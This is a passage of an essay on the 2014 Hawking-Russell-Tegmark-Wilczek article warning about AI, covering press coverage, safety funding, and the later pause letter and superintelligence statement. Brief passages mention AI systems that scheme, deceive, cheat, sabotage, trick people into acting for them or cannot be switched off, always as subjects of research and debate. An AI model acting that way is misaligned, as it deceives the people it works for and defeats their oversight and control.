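The article's clearest contribution may have been to bring Russell and Tegmark together. They had never met before Tegmark asked Russell to sign, and eight months later both were on the conference committee. Russell's standing among AI researchers probably helped recruit people who would have ignored an invitation from a cosmologist. But the two men moved in overlapping circles and might well have met without the article.

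### Researchers and money by 2026

More than 1,000 people worked at organisations devoted to AI safety in 2025, about 600 of them on technical problems and most of the rest on policy and advocacy. These rough figures leave out many university researchers. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) thought AI companies' own efforts looked thin and suggested that everyone concentrating on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

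Funding has grown even faster. The grantmakers listed in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, gave roughly $550 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that a single research group, FAR.AI in California, obtained commitments of more than $30 million in 2025, about 17 times what the whole world spent in 2014.

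| | 2014 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Money for AI safety | $1.75 million | About $550 million |
| Corporate investment in AI | $19.0 billion | $581.7 billion |
| Investment for each safety dollar | About $11,000 | About $1,100 |

Safety funding grew about ten times as fast as investment, but from so low a base that it was still only about 0.1% of investment. Both rows are imperfect measures. The grant figures cover advocacy and training as well as research, and the bulletin counts some grants twice, but they exclude what AI companies and governments spend on their own safety teams. The investment figures, from Stanford HAI, include takeovers, which do not necessarily fund new research. The gap is so wide that even large corrections to either row would not close it.

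Nearly three quarters of the 2025 grants came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The *AI safety funder bulletin* observes that all the big funders except OpenAI's foundation have been in the field for a long time. AI's fame has brought in few large new donors, which is disappointing for anyone who hoped, as the Future of Life Institute's founders did in 2014, that publicity would widen support.

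Companies and governments have begun to contribute in other ways. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised British safety researchers $50 million worth of computing a year for five years, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). Governments evidently still think the field needs more investment. Singapore called an international meeting of scientists in May 2026 to encourage it, so that safety research "keeps pace" with AI's capabilities, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

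The charge, as worded in the article, is out of date. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of accepted papers at the three main machine-learning conferences in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, according to an AI classifier applied to titles and abstracts. Only about one in six of the 2026 safety papers had a visible link to a specialised safety organisation or funder. Serious research now goes on well outside the non-profit institutes, and two of the four institutes named in the article no longer do any. Oxford closed FHI in 2024, and MIRI switched from technical research to campaigning the same year.

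The charge is harder to dismiss if it is limited to research on AI systems that scheme against or deceive people. Of more than 2,300 conference papers on safety since 2019, only 34 were mainly about such systems, and nine about keeping them from doing damage. Most of the papers deal with the faults of present systems, such as their vulnerability to malicious users, or with how those systems work internally. These counts leave out much of the work, which AI companies and non-profits publish on their own websites. Research on present systems may also be the best preparation for controlling stronger ones, but nobody can test that until the stronger ones exist.

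## How the press and other readers responded

Most people who heard about the article in 2014 probably read a news story about Stephen Hawking rather than the article itself. Reporters had usually seen The Independent's version, but some had seen only another news story. The article drew a small response in April, after the Huffington Post put it at the top of its front page, and a much larger one in the first days of May.

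### Readers in April

The earliest dated responses come from individual readers. On 22 April one blogger reposted *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines*, and another, who was sympathetic to the article, quoted its last paragraph under the title *We should take Skynet seriously*, a reference to the military computer network that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. Newspapers made the connection with killer robots more than a week later.

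Deepak Chopra, an American writer on alternative medicine, answered the Huffington Post version in *Why “Intelligent” Computers Are Dumber Than Your Ten-Year-Old*. He smiled through most of the article because the gap between fiction and reality seemed so wide, but he conceded that this was exactly the complacency the four writers were complaining about. He correctly described them as three physicists and a computer scientist, but his summary of their argument was less accurate. He took them to mean that computers were coming "dangerously close" to being able to turn on their makers, whereas they had written only that such machines were possible and had given no date.

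### People who already worried about AI

The fullest discussion of the Huffington Post version was on LessWrong, an online forum founded by Yudkowsky, where members had debated the risks of AI for years. The member who announced the article there found nothing new in it, but called it the biggest endorsement the cause had received so far and was "greatly pleased" that Russell had signed. Another member, startled to see Russell's name, gave little weight to the physicists, whom he or she considered "well outside their area of expertise". But having met Russell as a student, this member remembered him as thoughtful and not given to pet theories.

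Others questioned the choice of venue. One was not sure that appearing in the Huffington Post was a win, since the article ran alongside celebrity secrets and novelty photographs. Another replied that almost every large news site without a paywall now worked the same way. The member who had announced the article thought its organisers could have found a better publication with some care. Nobody in the discussion seems to have known that the New York Times and many other newspapers had turned the article down.

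One reader also complained that the article had too little argument to change the mind of anyone who wasn't already concerned. Somebody replied that it was simply an argument from authority, and that six paragraphs for that audience could hardly be more. This is a little harsh, because the article's point about arranging particles is a good argument. But the article never explains why a machine outside human control would do harm. Readers had only the authors' reputations to go on for that point, so it mattered a good deal whose reputation the newspapers chose to report.

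Several members treated the aliens' message as a practical problem and discussed whether people could build a friendly superintelligence before the aliens landed. One objected that the aliens would have had far longer to build theirs.

Another member worked out that the article came from Tegmark's new institute and that its authors sat on the institute's advisory board, facts their biographies had left out. This raised a concern about funding, because the institute had described itself as a sister of Tegmark's existing physics charity, which took grants from the John Templeton Foundation, a funder with an interest in religion. The concern was reasonable, but by Tegmark's account the money came from Tallinn.

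Some members also promoted the article. One posted it to several Reddit forums under a catchy title and reminded the others that asking for votes was against the rules. The member then regretted that the title had not emphasized the danger enough, believing, as journalists did, that a more alarming title would attract more readers.

### The first days of May

The Independent published its version on Thursday 1 May, and the Daily Mail had a story the next day. The news agencies followed on Saturday. Danielle Haynes of the American agency UPI named all four authors, gave their universities and quoted the sentence about the lack of serious research. UPI ran her report under a headline warning against dismissing AI, with a line beneath it about the shortage of research. The site Space Daily ran the same report as *Stephen Hawking says threat of artificial intelligence a real concern*, without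 that line.

Other reports were further removed from the original article. Business Standard's *AI could be the 'worst thing ever for humanity': Stephen Hawking* (2014) came from the Indian news agency ANI, which summarised a report by the American technology site CNET. Deccan Chronicle's *Dr Stephen Hawking warns on Artificial Intelligence* (2014) did not mention his co-authors and attributed a passage from the joint text to him with "he wrote". A Chinese-language newspaper, relying on The Independent, reported on the same day that Hawking thought AI might cause human extinction. The Swedish business daily Dagens Industri also ran the story under Hawking's name. The Onion, an American satirical newspaper, published its usual selection of invented opinions from the public.

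More responses followed on Monday 5 May, and Moss posted her notice for the Cambridge philosophers on Tuesday 6 May. On 9 May, the columnist James Hamblin complained in The Atlantic that few people seemed to care that Hawking had warned of a threat to humanity.

Miles Klee of the Daily Dot, a site about internet culture, had the opposite impression. In *Stephen Hawking did not just predict the end of civilization*, he complained that one "measured column" had sent the world into "a tailspin of abject fear". Neither writer had measured how people reacted, and both could have been partly right, since a frightening headline can spread widely without changing what many people worry about the following week.

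### How four authors became one

The Independent was the first to single out Hawking, naming only him in its headline and a photograph caption. By 5 May, other headlines had also focused on him, including TheBlaze's *Stephen Hawking's Ominous Warning About Robots* (2014), the blog Neatorama's *Stephen Hawking is Terrified of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), and Business Insider's *The Most Famous Physicist In The World Is Worried About Artificial Intelligence* (2014), which continues "Wiping Out Humanity".

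Rougeau's piece for the technology site TechRadar, *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control*, presented the threat as something more familiar, the assistant on its readers' phones. The original article mentions Siri only as a sign of how much money was going into AI. Rougeau also told readers that computers more powerful than the brain were likely within decades, a forecast the four authors had avoided. Although the headline names only Hawking, the text named all four, quoted their remark that the potential benefits were "huge" and listed the four institutes.

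Reporters often kept in the text what the headline had dropped. ANI's summary mentions "enormous benefits", and the Chinese-language report includes the hope of ending war, disease and poverty. Both reports, as well as UPI's, include the complaint about research. The 2014 article ends by telling readers to ask what they can do to improve the chances of "reaping the benefits and avoiding the risks". TheBlaze presented this line as a quotation in its subheading but cut the benefits, leaving only what readers can do "to avoid the risks".

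The press neglected Russell's expertise most of all. UPI mentioned his job, but most of the other reports gave little sign that an AI researcher had signed the article. Although Russell was an AI expert and had co-written the article, ANI's version said that Hawking seemed "not to trust the so-called AI experts".

The institutes that stood to gain from the article also differed in whom they credited. A notice on the Future of Humanity Institute's website credited the warning to Hawking alone and described him as citing the institute's work, although the article only lists the institute as a place where research was going on. *Complacency in the face of AI risk*, from CSER in Cambridge, named all four men and called the risks "very plausible".

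One of the few headlines without Hawking's name appeared on a website run by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The Kurzweil Library's *Are we taking AI seriously enough?* (2014) named all four authors and quoted their complaint about research. It illustrated the danger with a photograph of a Reaper drone and did not mention the singularity, although Kurzweil had popularized the term.

Some retellings also changed what Hawking was said to have called the worst mistake in history. Klee objected in particular to a headline on the science site io9, "Stephen Hawking Says A.I. Could Be Our 'Worst Mistake In History'", which presented AI itself as the mistake.

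| Where the phrase appeared | What the mistake would be |
|---|---|
| The article | Dismissing highly intelligent machines as mere science fiction |
| Haynes, for UPI | Dismissing the threat of AI |
| Future of Humanity Institute | Dismissing the dangers of advanced AI |
| Deccan Chronicle | Dismissing the film as science fiction |
| io9's headline | AI |

UPI's wording and the institute's are fair paraphrases, since the authors did think that people were ignoring a danger. The io9 headline reverses the meaning by making AI itself the mistake, which would presumably be a reason to stop building it. The authors thought the mistake was to ignore AI. They wanted people to study it and did not ask anyone to stop building it.

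Careless editors were only partly to blame for this. The article carried the name of Hawking, the most famous scientist in the world, though he probably did not draft it, and his fame was the main reason that anyone reported it. It also opened with a Hollywood film and included the claim that AI might be the last event in human history, which gave editors who wanted a frightening story about Hawking most of what they needed.

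### Tegmark and the Daily Mail

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark recalls rolling his eyes at a Daily Mail headline, "Stephen Hawking Warns That Rise of Robots May Be Disastrous for Mankind". In an endnote, he calls the story an example of "classic robot alarmism" and dates it to 2 May 2014, the day after The Independent published the article. He gives a different headline there, about AI potentially being the worst thing to happen to humanity, so the two are probably halves of one long title.

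The date shows that he was complaining about coverage of his own article, though he doesn't tell his readers this. A few pages earlier he had proudly described the attention the article attracted. The second half of the headline is also close to the article's wording, "potentially the best or worst thing to happen to humanity in history", but leaves out "best".

Tegmark's objection to the robots is still a good one. He wrote that stories of this kind usually come with a picture of an armed, evil-looking machine, and that they combine three mistakes by suggesting that the danger depends on machines becoming conscious, turning evil and having bodies. A superintelligent program with an internet connection could pay people to act for it or trick them into doing so. The article never uses the word "robot", and its argument does not rely on consciousness or malice. But it did not rule them out,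 and its readers had just seen the trailers for a film about an uploaded man who takes over people's bodies.

### Sceptical replies

The most substantial criticism in those weeks came from Andrew Leonard, a columnist at the online magazine Salon. *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger*, in the trade publication Electronic Design, quoted him at length and disagreed with him. Leonard thought that runaway AI was one of the oldest themes in science fiction, and that the warning was notable only because it came from Hawking. He argued that self-driving cars, Siri and Watson owed their success to cheap sensors, fast processors and pattern matching on large amounts of data. He also argued that machines were "still just doing what they're told to do" and that real machine intelligence was hardly any closer than it had been twenty years before.

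Leonard was right about where the warning got its publicity and that a self-driving car has no mind, but his main argument now looks wrong. He saw fast processors and pattern matching on enormous amounts of data as a substitute for machine intelligence, when they were one of the routes towards it. They turned out to be much of what engineers needed to build the AI systems of the following decade, which did far more than anyone would have expected from the *Jeopardy!* winner.

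Electronic Design's columnist accepted that there had been little progress towards a thinking machine, perhaps since Alan Turing's time, but replied that no physical law forbade one. The columnist suggested that self-awareness might emerge from a large enough network of logic gates, much as a traffic jam emerges from cars and roads. Even without self-awareness, the columnist argued, a complex system given a goal such as maximising the return on an investment or eliminating threats to the airspace over Washington could behave in unpredictable and harmful ways. The speculation about logic gates is weak, since nobody knows what produces self-awareness. The argument about goals is much better and answers Leonard directly, because a machine that does exactly what it is told can be dangerous if the instruction is bad. It also explains how such a machine could cause harm, which Hawking, Russell,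 Tegmark and Wilczek had not done. The column appeared about a week before Russell, on American radio, compared such a machine to a genie.

A music blogger's post of 2 May, *Artificial Intelligence and the Wisdom of Physicists* (2014), objected to the authors rather than the argument. The blogger had learned to worry when physicists discussed AI, because of Roger Penrose. The blogger complained that a colleague had pointed out flaws in Penrose's first book against AI, and that Penrose then wrote a second that did not properly answer them. It is fair to be wary of physicists outside their field, but Penrose's error, if it was one, was to underestimate what machines could do. The post also describes the article as Hawking's, "with assistance from" the other three. This made the objection look much stronger than it was, because Russell is an AI researcher.

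Klee made the opposite complaint, that reporters had turned a balanced article into a prophecy of doom. He restored the paragraph on benefits and pointed out that the four scientists wanted more attention to long-term outcomes, not an end to AI research. But he overcorrected by reducing their warning to the idea that computers should not be in charge of nuclear missiles. He quoted the risks from weapons and economic upheaval but left out the passage on superhuman machines and the doubt about whether anyone could control them. That passage is the most alarming part of the article and the one the scientists cared about most.

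Tegmark's group had wanted above all to reach working AI researchers, but public replies from them in those weeks are hard to find, apart from Russell's own. On 11 May the robotics site Robohub carried *Stephen Hawking on the risks of AI* (2014), in which John Payne reproduced the article's opening lines with a link and added no comment. The well-known rebuttals by Brooks and others came in November, after Musk had joined the argument. Researchers may have thought the article too vague to need an answer, not seen it, or preferred not to quarrel in public with Hawking.

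### Whether the front page started a wave

In the first chapter of his book, Tegmark credits the Huffington Post's decision to put the article on its front page with "a wave of media coverage" about AI safety. He says the wave continued until the end of 2014 and drew in Musk, Bill Gates and other technology leaders. In the epilogue he writes, more modestly, that the article "helped ignite the public debate".

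Judging roughly by the dates of the responses, the article's second publication, in The Independent, seems to have produced the burst of news coverage. If the first version's place on the front page had set it off, news reports should have appeared in the last ten days of April, but the dated responses from those days are blog posts and forum comments. The news agencies, the Daily Mail and the technology sites covered the article from 2 May onwards, usually citing The Independent. LessWrong also had a second thread, *Hawking on AI*, whose author had come across the British version and noticed that it was nearly the same text.

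This is not conclusive, because old web pages disappear and some reports from April may be lost. An editor at The Independent may also have taken the article because it had done well on the Huffington Post, in which case the front page would have helped indirectly.

The coverage later in the year had other immediate causes.

| Date in 2014 | Event | Known connection with the article |
|---|---|---|
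| 18 April | *Transcendence* opens in the United States | The authors used it as their opening |
| July | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* comes out in Britain | None; it was in press before the article reached The Independent |
| 2 August | Musk recommends the book on Twitter | None |
| October | Musk speaks at MIT | He was by then advising Tegmark's institute |
| 2 December | The BBC broadcasts an interview with Hawking | He was one of the authors |

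*Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat* (2014), a mid-September post on the community site MetaFilter, linked to press coverage of Bostrom's book, including an extract in Slate headlined "You Should Be Terrified of Superintelligent Machines", a review in the magazine Reason and a long piece in the Chronicle of Higher Education.

Musk's interest in AI did not depend on the article either. In June he told the American business channel CNBC that he invested in AI companies partly to keep an eye on them. On 2 August he tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes" and recommended Bostrom's book. Tegmark writes that this was how Musk came to his attention, which suggests that Musk was not responding to the article. Tegmark then telephoned him, and Musk agreed to join the institute's advisory board.

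The institute therefore had a connection with Musk's next famous remark but did not plan it. At MIT in October, Musk spent about an hour discussing space exploration. At the end, by Tegmark's account, a student asked an unrelated question about AI. Musk replied that "we are summoning the demon", which Dazed quoted along with his description of AI as humanity's "biggest existential threat". Most reporters ignored the hour on space. Tegmark was dismayed, and the episode helped persuade him to keep journalists out of the Puerto Rico conference.

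The BBC reported that a question about the new version of his speech system prompted Hawking's warning in a December interview. His answer, that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", was shorter and bleaker than the article, and this time the words were certainly his own. Mark Bishop, a computer scientist at Goldsmiths in London, later replied that Hawking was wrong about computers matching every human ability but right that even limited machines might threaten humanity's existence. The Conversation's *Is Stephen Hawking right?* credited Hawking with having "revived" the debate, which implies that it had died down by December and had not continued without a break since April.

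Gates, the other technology leader whom Tegmark names, said in January 2015 that he agreed with Musk, too late to be part of a wave that lasted for the rest of 2014. In autumn 2015, Scientific American's *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?* made a stronger claim than Tegmark's, that Gates, Hawking and Musk had all been responding to an initiative of Tegmark's. That claim is hard to reconcile with Musk's tweet or with a BBC question about a speech system.

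The article could still have encouraged later coverage in ways that are hard to trace. Journalists who met Hawking after May had a good reason to ask him about AI, and an editor who had seen the Hawking story do well would have been quicker to accept a review of Bostrom's book. Both effects are likely, but nobody can say how large they were.

The best-known study of press coverage in this period is by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, the organiser of the 2008–09 panel. They examined thirty years of New York Times coverage of AI, up to 2016, and paid online workers to judge whether paragraphs mentioning AI were optimistic or pessimistic and which hopes and fears they expressed. Discussion of AI had risen sharply since 2009 and was consistently more hopeful than fearful, although worries about losing control of AI had grown in the later years of the study. These overall trends cannot settle how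 the press responded to the 2014 article.

The rise began five years before the article, so its authors were joining an existing trend. Annual figures also cannot separate the effect of an article in May from that of a book in July or an interview in December. The study covers only one newspaper, which had refused to print the article. Weekly counts from many newspapers would be a better test, but the effect of the Huffington Post's front page would still be hard to separate from that of a film that opened the same weekend.

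## How the article's words and its request were used afterwards

The article's wording is easier to trace than its effect on the press, because Hawking kept using it. On 19 October 2016 he spoke at the opening of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a £10 million venture by Cambridge, Oxford, Berkeley and Imperial College London. His speech, transcribed in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, largely repeats the 2014 text with newer examples. He still cited self-driving cars as a recent landmark, but replaced a computer's victory at *Jeopardy!* with one at the board game Go. He no longer listed war among the evils AI might end, and he added the hope of repairing some of the damage industry had done to nature.

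Other changes made Hawking's claims stronger. The article called AI "potentially the best or worst thing" to happen to humanity, whereas he now said that powerful AI "will be either the best, or the worst". The new wording rules out a mixed outcome, such as better medicine alongside high unemployment. He also said that AI could develop "a will of its own" in conflict with ours, which is closer to the evil robots that annoyed Tegmark than to anything in the article.

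Hawking told his audience that in 2014 "I and a few others called for more research". The article did not quite call for that, but his remark shows that he thought it had.

Hawking's endorsement of Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0* began with the article's last sentence, slightly altered. Tegmark had probably drafted that sentence himself. The endorsement included the words "not only scientists, industrialists and generals", which The Independent had cut, so whoever prepared it was working from the Huffington Post version.

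### A chapter under one name

The largest reuse came after Hawking's death, in *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* (2018), which his family and colleagues completed. Its chapter on AI contains most of the article, often word for word, including the physical argument about particles, Good's self-improving machines, the list of "out-" verbs, and the sentence about who controls AI and whether anyone can. The chapter omits the reference to *Transcendence*. It puts the complaint about the lack of serious research in the past tense, and Hawking adds that things are changing. The aliens send a "text message", as they did in the Huffington Post.

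The chapter also explains why a machine outside human control would do harm, which the 2014 article did not. Hawking writes that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". His example is someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who may have nothing against ants but will still flood an anthill that is in the way. He had already used it in answers to Reddit users in October 2015, and Tegmark has a shorter version in *Life 3.0*, so this passage may not have been Hawking's alone either.

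In September 2022 Hawking's publisher reissued the chapter and another on extraterrestrial life as a £5.99 paperback, Hawking (2022), *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*. Quotations from Hawking on AI taken from either book may therefore come from the 2014 article, which four people signed.

### The aliens' message

In *Human Compatible*, Russell recalls using the alien analogy in his 2013 talk and reprints a later version written as emails. The aliens warn the United Nations that they are coming and receive an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office. Russell adds that people have some say over AI, which the article does not mention.

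Russell used the comparison first, if he remembers the 2013 talk correctly. Hawking is another possible source, because he had already spoken publicly about aliens. The astrophysicist Mario Livio connected aliens with intelligent machines soon after the article. In *Intelligent Machines*, Livio (2015) recalled Hawking's 2010 warning that a more advanced civilisation would probably destroy humanity. But Hawking was warning that aliens might be hostile, while the article's joke is about people who fail to prepare, which is also Russell's point.

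The 2014 article compared superintelligence to aliens who would arrive whatever anyone did, and used the comparison to argue for preparation. Tegmark has since used it to argue that everybody should have a say in whether superintelligence is built, because a few companies were pursuing it. In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), he said that building a smarter species would be like letting superior aliens invade.

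### The pause letter of 2023

In July 2015 Hawking, Russell and Tegmark signed an open letter asking for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. It was the first ban they had backed since the article. On AI in general they still asked for research, as they had in the open letter of that January.

That changed with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They said the pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules requiring systems to be "safe beyond a reasonable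 doubt".

Parts of the 2023 letter read like a harsher version of the article. The article had imagined machines outsmarting markets and out-inventing researchers, and the letter's signatories asked about minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The article treated control as a long-term question, whereas the signatories wrote that nobody, including the makers, could reliably control the systems that laboratories were already building. They still wanted public money for safety research, but they also called for new regulators, audits, liability for harm and the tracking of large pools of computing power.

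Russell and Tegmark both signed. So did several others close to the events of 2014, including Koch, who had discussed the film with Russell on the radio, and Selman, who had co-chaired the panel that doubted an intelligence explosion. Wilczek probably did not sign. The institute's selection of prominent signatories would normally include a Nobel laureate, and he is not in it, though he could be in the full list, which had reached 31,810 names by 2026.

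No leading company paused its AI experiments as the letter asked. Russell complained in the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About* that people had mistaken the letter for a call to ban AI research. The signatories had written that they did not want a pause in AI development generally, which supports his reading.

### The superintelligence statement of 2025

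On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a much shorter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that development will proceed "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". More than 134,000 people had signed by 2026. The institute's press release, reposted the following March as Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists Russell and Wilczek among the signatories, and Tegmark spoke for the campaign as the institute's president. The article's three living authors had therefore all come to support a legal limit.

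| | 2014 article | 2023 letter | 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Ask what can be done to gain the benefits and avoid the risks | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Prohibit the development of superintelligence |
| Who should act | "All of us" | AI laboratories, or governments if they fail to | Not specified |
| How long | Not applicable | At least six months | Until there is scientific consensus and public support |
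| Authors in support | All four | Russell and Tegmark | Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek |

Signatories of the statement disagree about whether it calls for a ban. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Russell's description would fit drug regulation, which forbids companies to sell a medicine until trials show that it is safe, but is not considered a ban on medicine. However, drug companies know which trials they have to run and who will judge them, while the statement specifies neither. It also requires public approval, which drug companies do not need for each new medicine. As written, the statement is a prohibition that could be lifted, but nobody has yet specified how.

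The scope of the prohibition is also uncertain. The statement's preamble defines superintelligence as significantly outperforming all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but the press release says only "most". A machine could meet the looser definition years before the stricter one. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, a sympathetic commentary written soon after the release, argued that any reasonable version of the rule would hardly affect AI development, because it would apply only to actions with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence. This argument was more plausible in 2025 than at the end of 2026, when AI systems were already speeding up the design of their successors.

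Tegmark overstated the public support when he said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The institute's poll had found only that 5% supported the existing unregulated development. The other 95% would include people with no opinion and people who wanted a race with more rules. A better measure is the clear majority, 64%, who thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable.

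### Why the authors wanted limits

Russell's change is the best documented. In *Human Compatible* he put superintelligence about eighty years away, which he called more conservative than the typical researcher's estimate, but he warned that a single breakthrough could bring it suddenly. In his review, *Russell's Human Compatible*, the economist Robin Hanson took Russell to be asking only for a few people to look into the problem. Russell also argued against ending AI research. The Next Web reported that he thought a ban would throw away a "golden opportunity" to improve human life and would be unenforceable because nobody knew "which ideas and equations to ban".

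By June 2026 Russell was warning of human extinction and saying that humanity was losing control of AI, according to the German news report *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026). This does not strictly contradict his earlier position, since a ban on superintelligence would leave most AI research legal. His point about equations is also weaker now, because the leading systems of the 2020s needed enormous data centres, which inspectors can find more easily than equations. But if better algorithms reduce the computing power required, enforcement will become harder again.

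Tegmark's main reason is that work on control has fallen behind. In the Lifeboat Foundation's *Can We Prevent AI Superintelligence From Controlling Us?* (2025), he said people were "much closer" to knowing how to build superintelligence than how to control it. More research would solve this only if it caught up in time, and in October 2025 he reported estimates that superintelligence was two, five or ten years away. Safety research had grown since 2014 but was still tiny compared with investment in AI.

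Tegmark also blames competition. Zazoom Social News' *Max Tegmark lancia l'allarme sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), an Italian item from October, reports that he described Musk and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, as prisoners of the same race. If he is right, persuading one company to be careful achieves little, because its rivals will carry on. A rule that binds all of them would stop each company from using competition as an excuse.

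In his 2023 essay *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark borrowed from the comedy *Don't Look Up* and compared the response to AI with a society ignoring an approaching asteroid. He again complained that people were failing to prepare, as he had in the 2014 article, but he also asked for a pause on larger models.

Wilczek's later views are harder to classify. In *Ecology of Intelligence* (2019), he said that machines would take "decades, if not centuries" to overtake human intelligence, and called the delay fortunate. More recently, in CERN's *Frank Wilczek in Conversation*, he said he worked with ChatGPT every day and that it had changed his life. He acknowledged dangers but considered AI "a very positive development" overall. He expected machines to eventually become curious and somewhat self-aware, and hoped they would come to love beauty as physicists do.

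All of this is compatible with signing the 2025 statement, whose preamble praises AI tools and objects only to superintelligence. Wilczek could also have signed it without shortening his forecast, because someone who thinks superintelligence is a century away gives up very little by agreeing not to build it yet. His signature is therefore weaker evidence of alarm than Russell's.

### The case for research without limits

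Many people who accept the danger do not want a ban. In May 2023, two months after the pause letter, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence declaration that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* also lists Russell as a signatory. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, contrasted the declaration's brevity with the March letter, which called for a six-month moratorium. The declaration did not require the three company heads to stop training larger models, and they continued to train them.

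One argument for continuing is that if a careful company stops, only careless ones will be left. Tegmark says that the heads of AI companies tell him privately that superintelligence is inevitable, and that each thinks only he can build it safely, which cannot be true of all of them. The argument is a good reason not to stop alone, but not a reason to oppose a rule that everyone has to obey.

It is less clear whether governments could agree on such a rule. Tegmark points to human cloning, which scientists and the public rejected despite the possible profits. The precedent is imperfect because the United States never passed a federal ban, and a cloned child would take two decades to grow up, whereas AI earns money at once and armies want it. The 2023 letter also cites the modification of human embryos, but a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018. Governments have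 also not yet agreed on the autonomous-weapons treaty that the article mentioned.

The statement's demand for scientific consensus also poses a difficulty. Much of what researchers know about cheating and sabotage by AI systems comes from studying capable models. If they are forbidden to build a superintelligence, they will have to judge its safety from weaker machines, which may behave differently. Supporters can answer that this is a reason for caution, since the alternative is to discover the faults in a machine that people can no longer switch off. Researchers would also remain free to study everything short of superintelligence, and their work is the most likely way to produce the consensus that would end the prohibition.

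OpenAI's leaders have moved part of the way towards limits. Early in 2023 the company wrote that developers might at some point need to agree to slow the growth of computing power for new models, and the pause letter's signatories replied, "That point is now." More than three years later, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wanted laboratories to agree on how far superintelligence should go, with safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The 2025 signatories want none of those steps to begin until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public consents.
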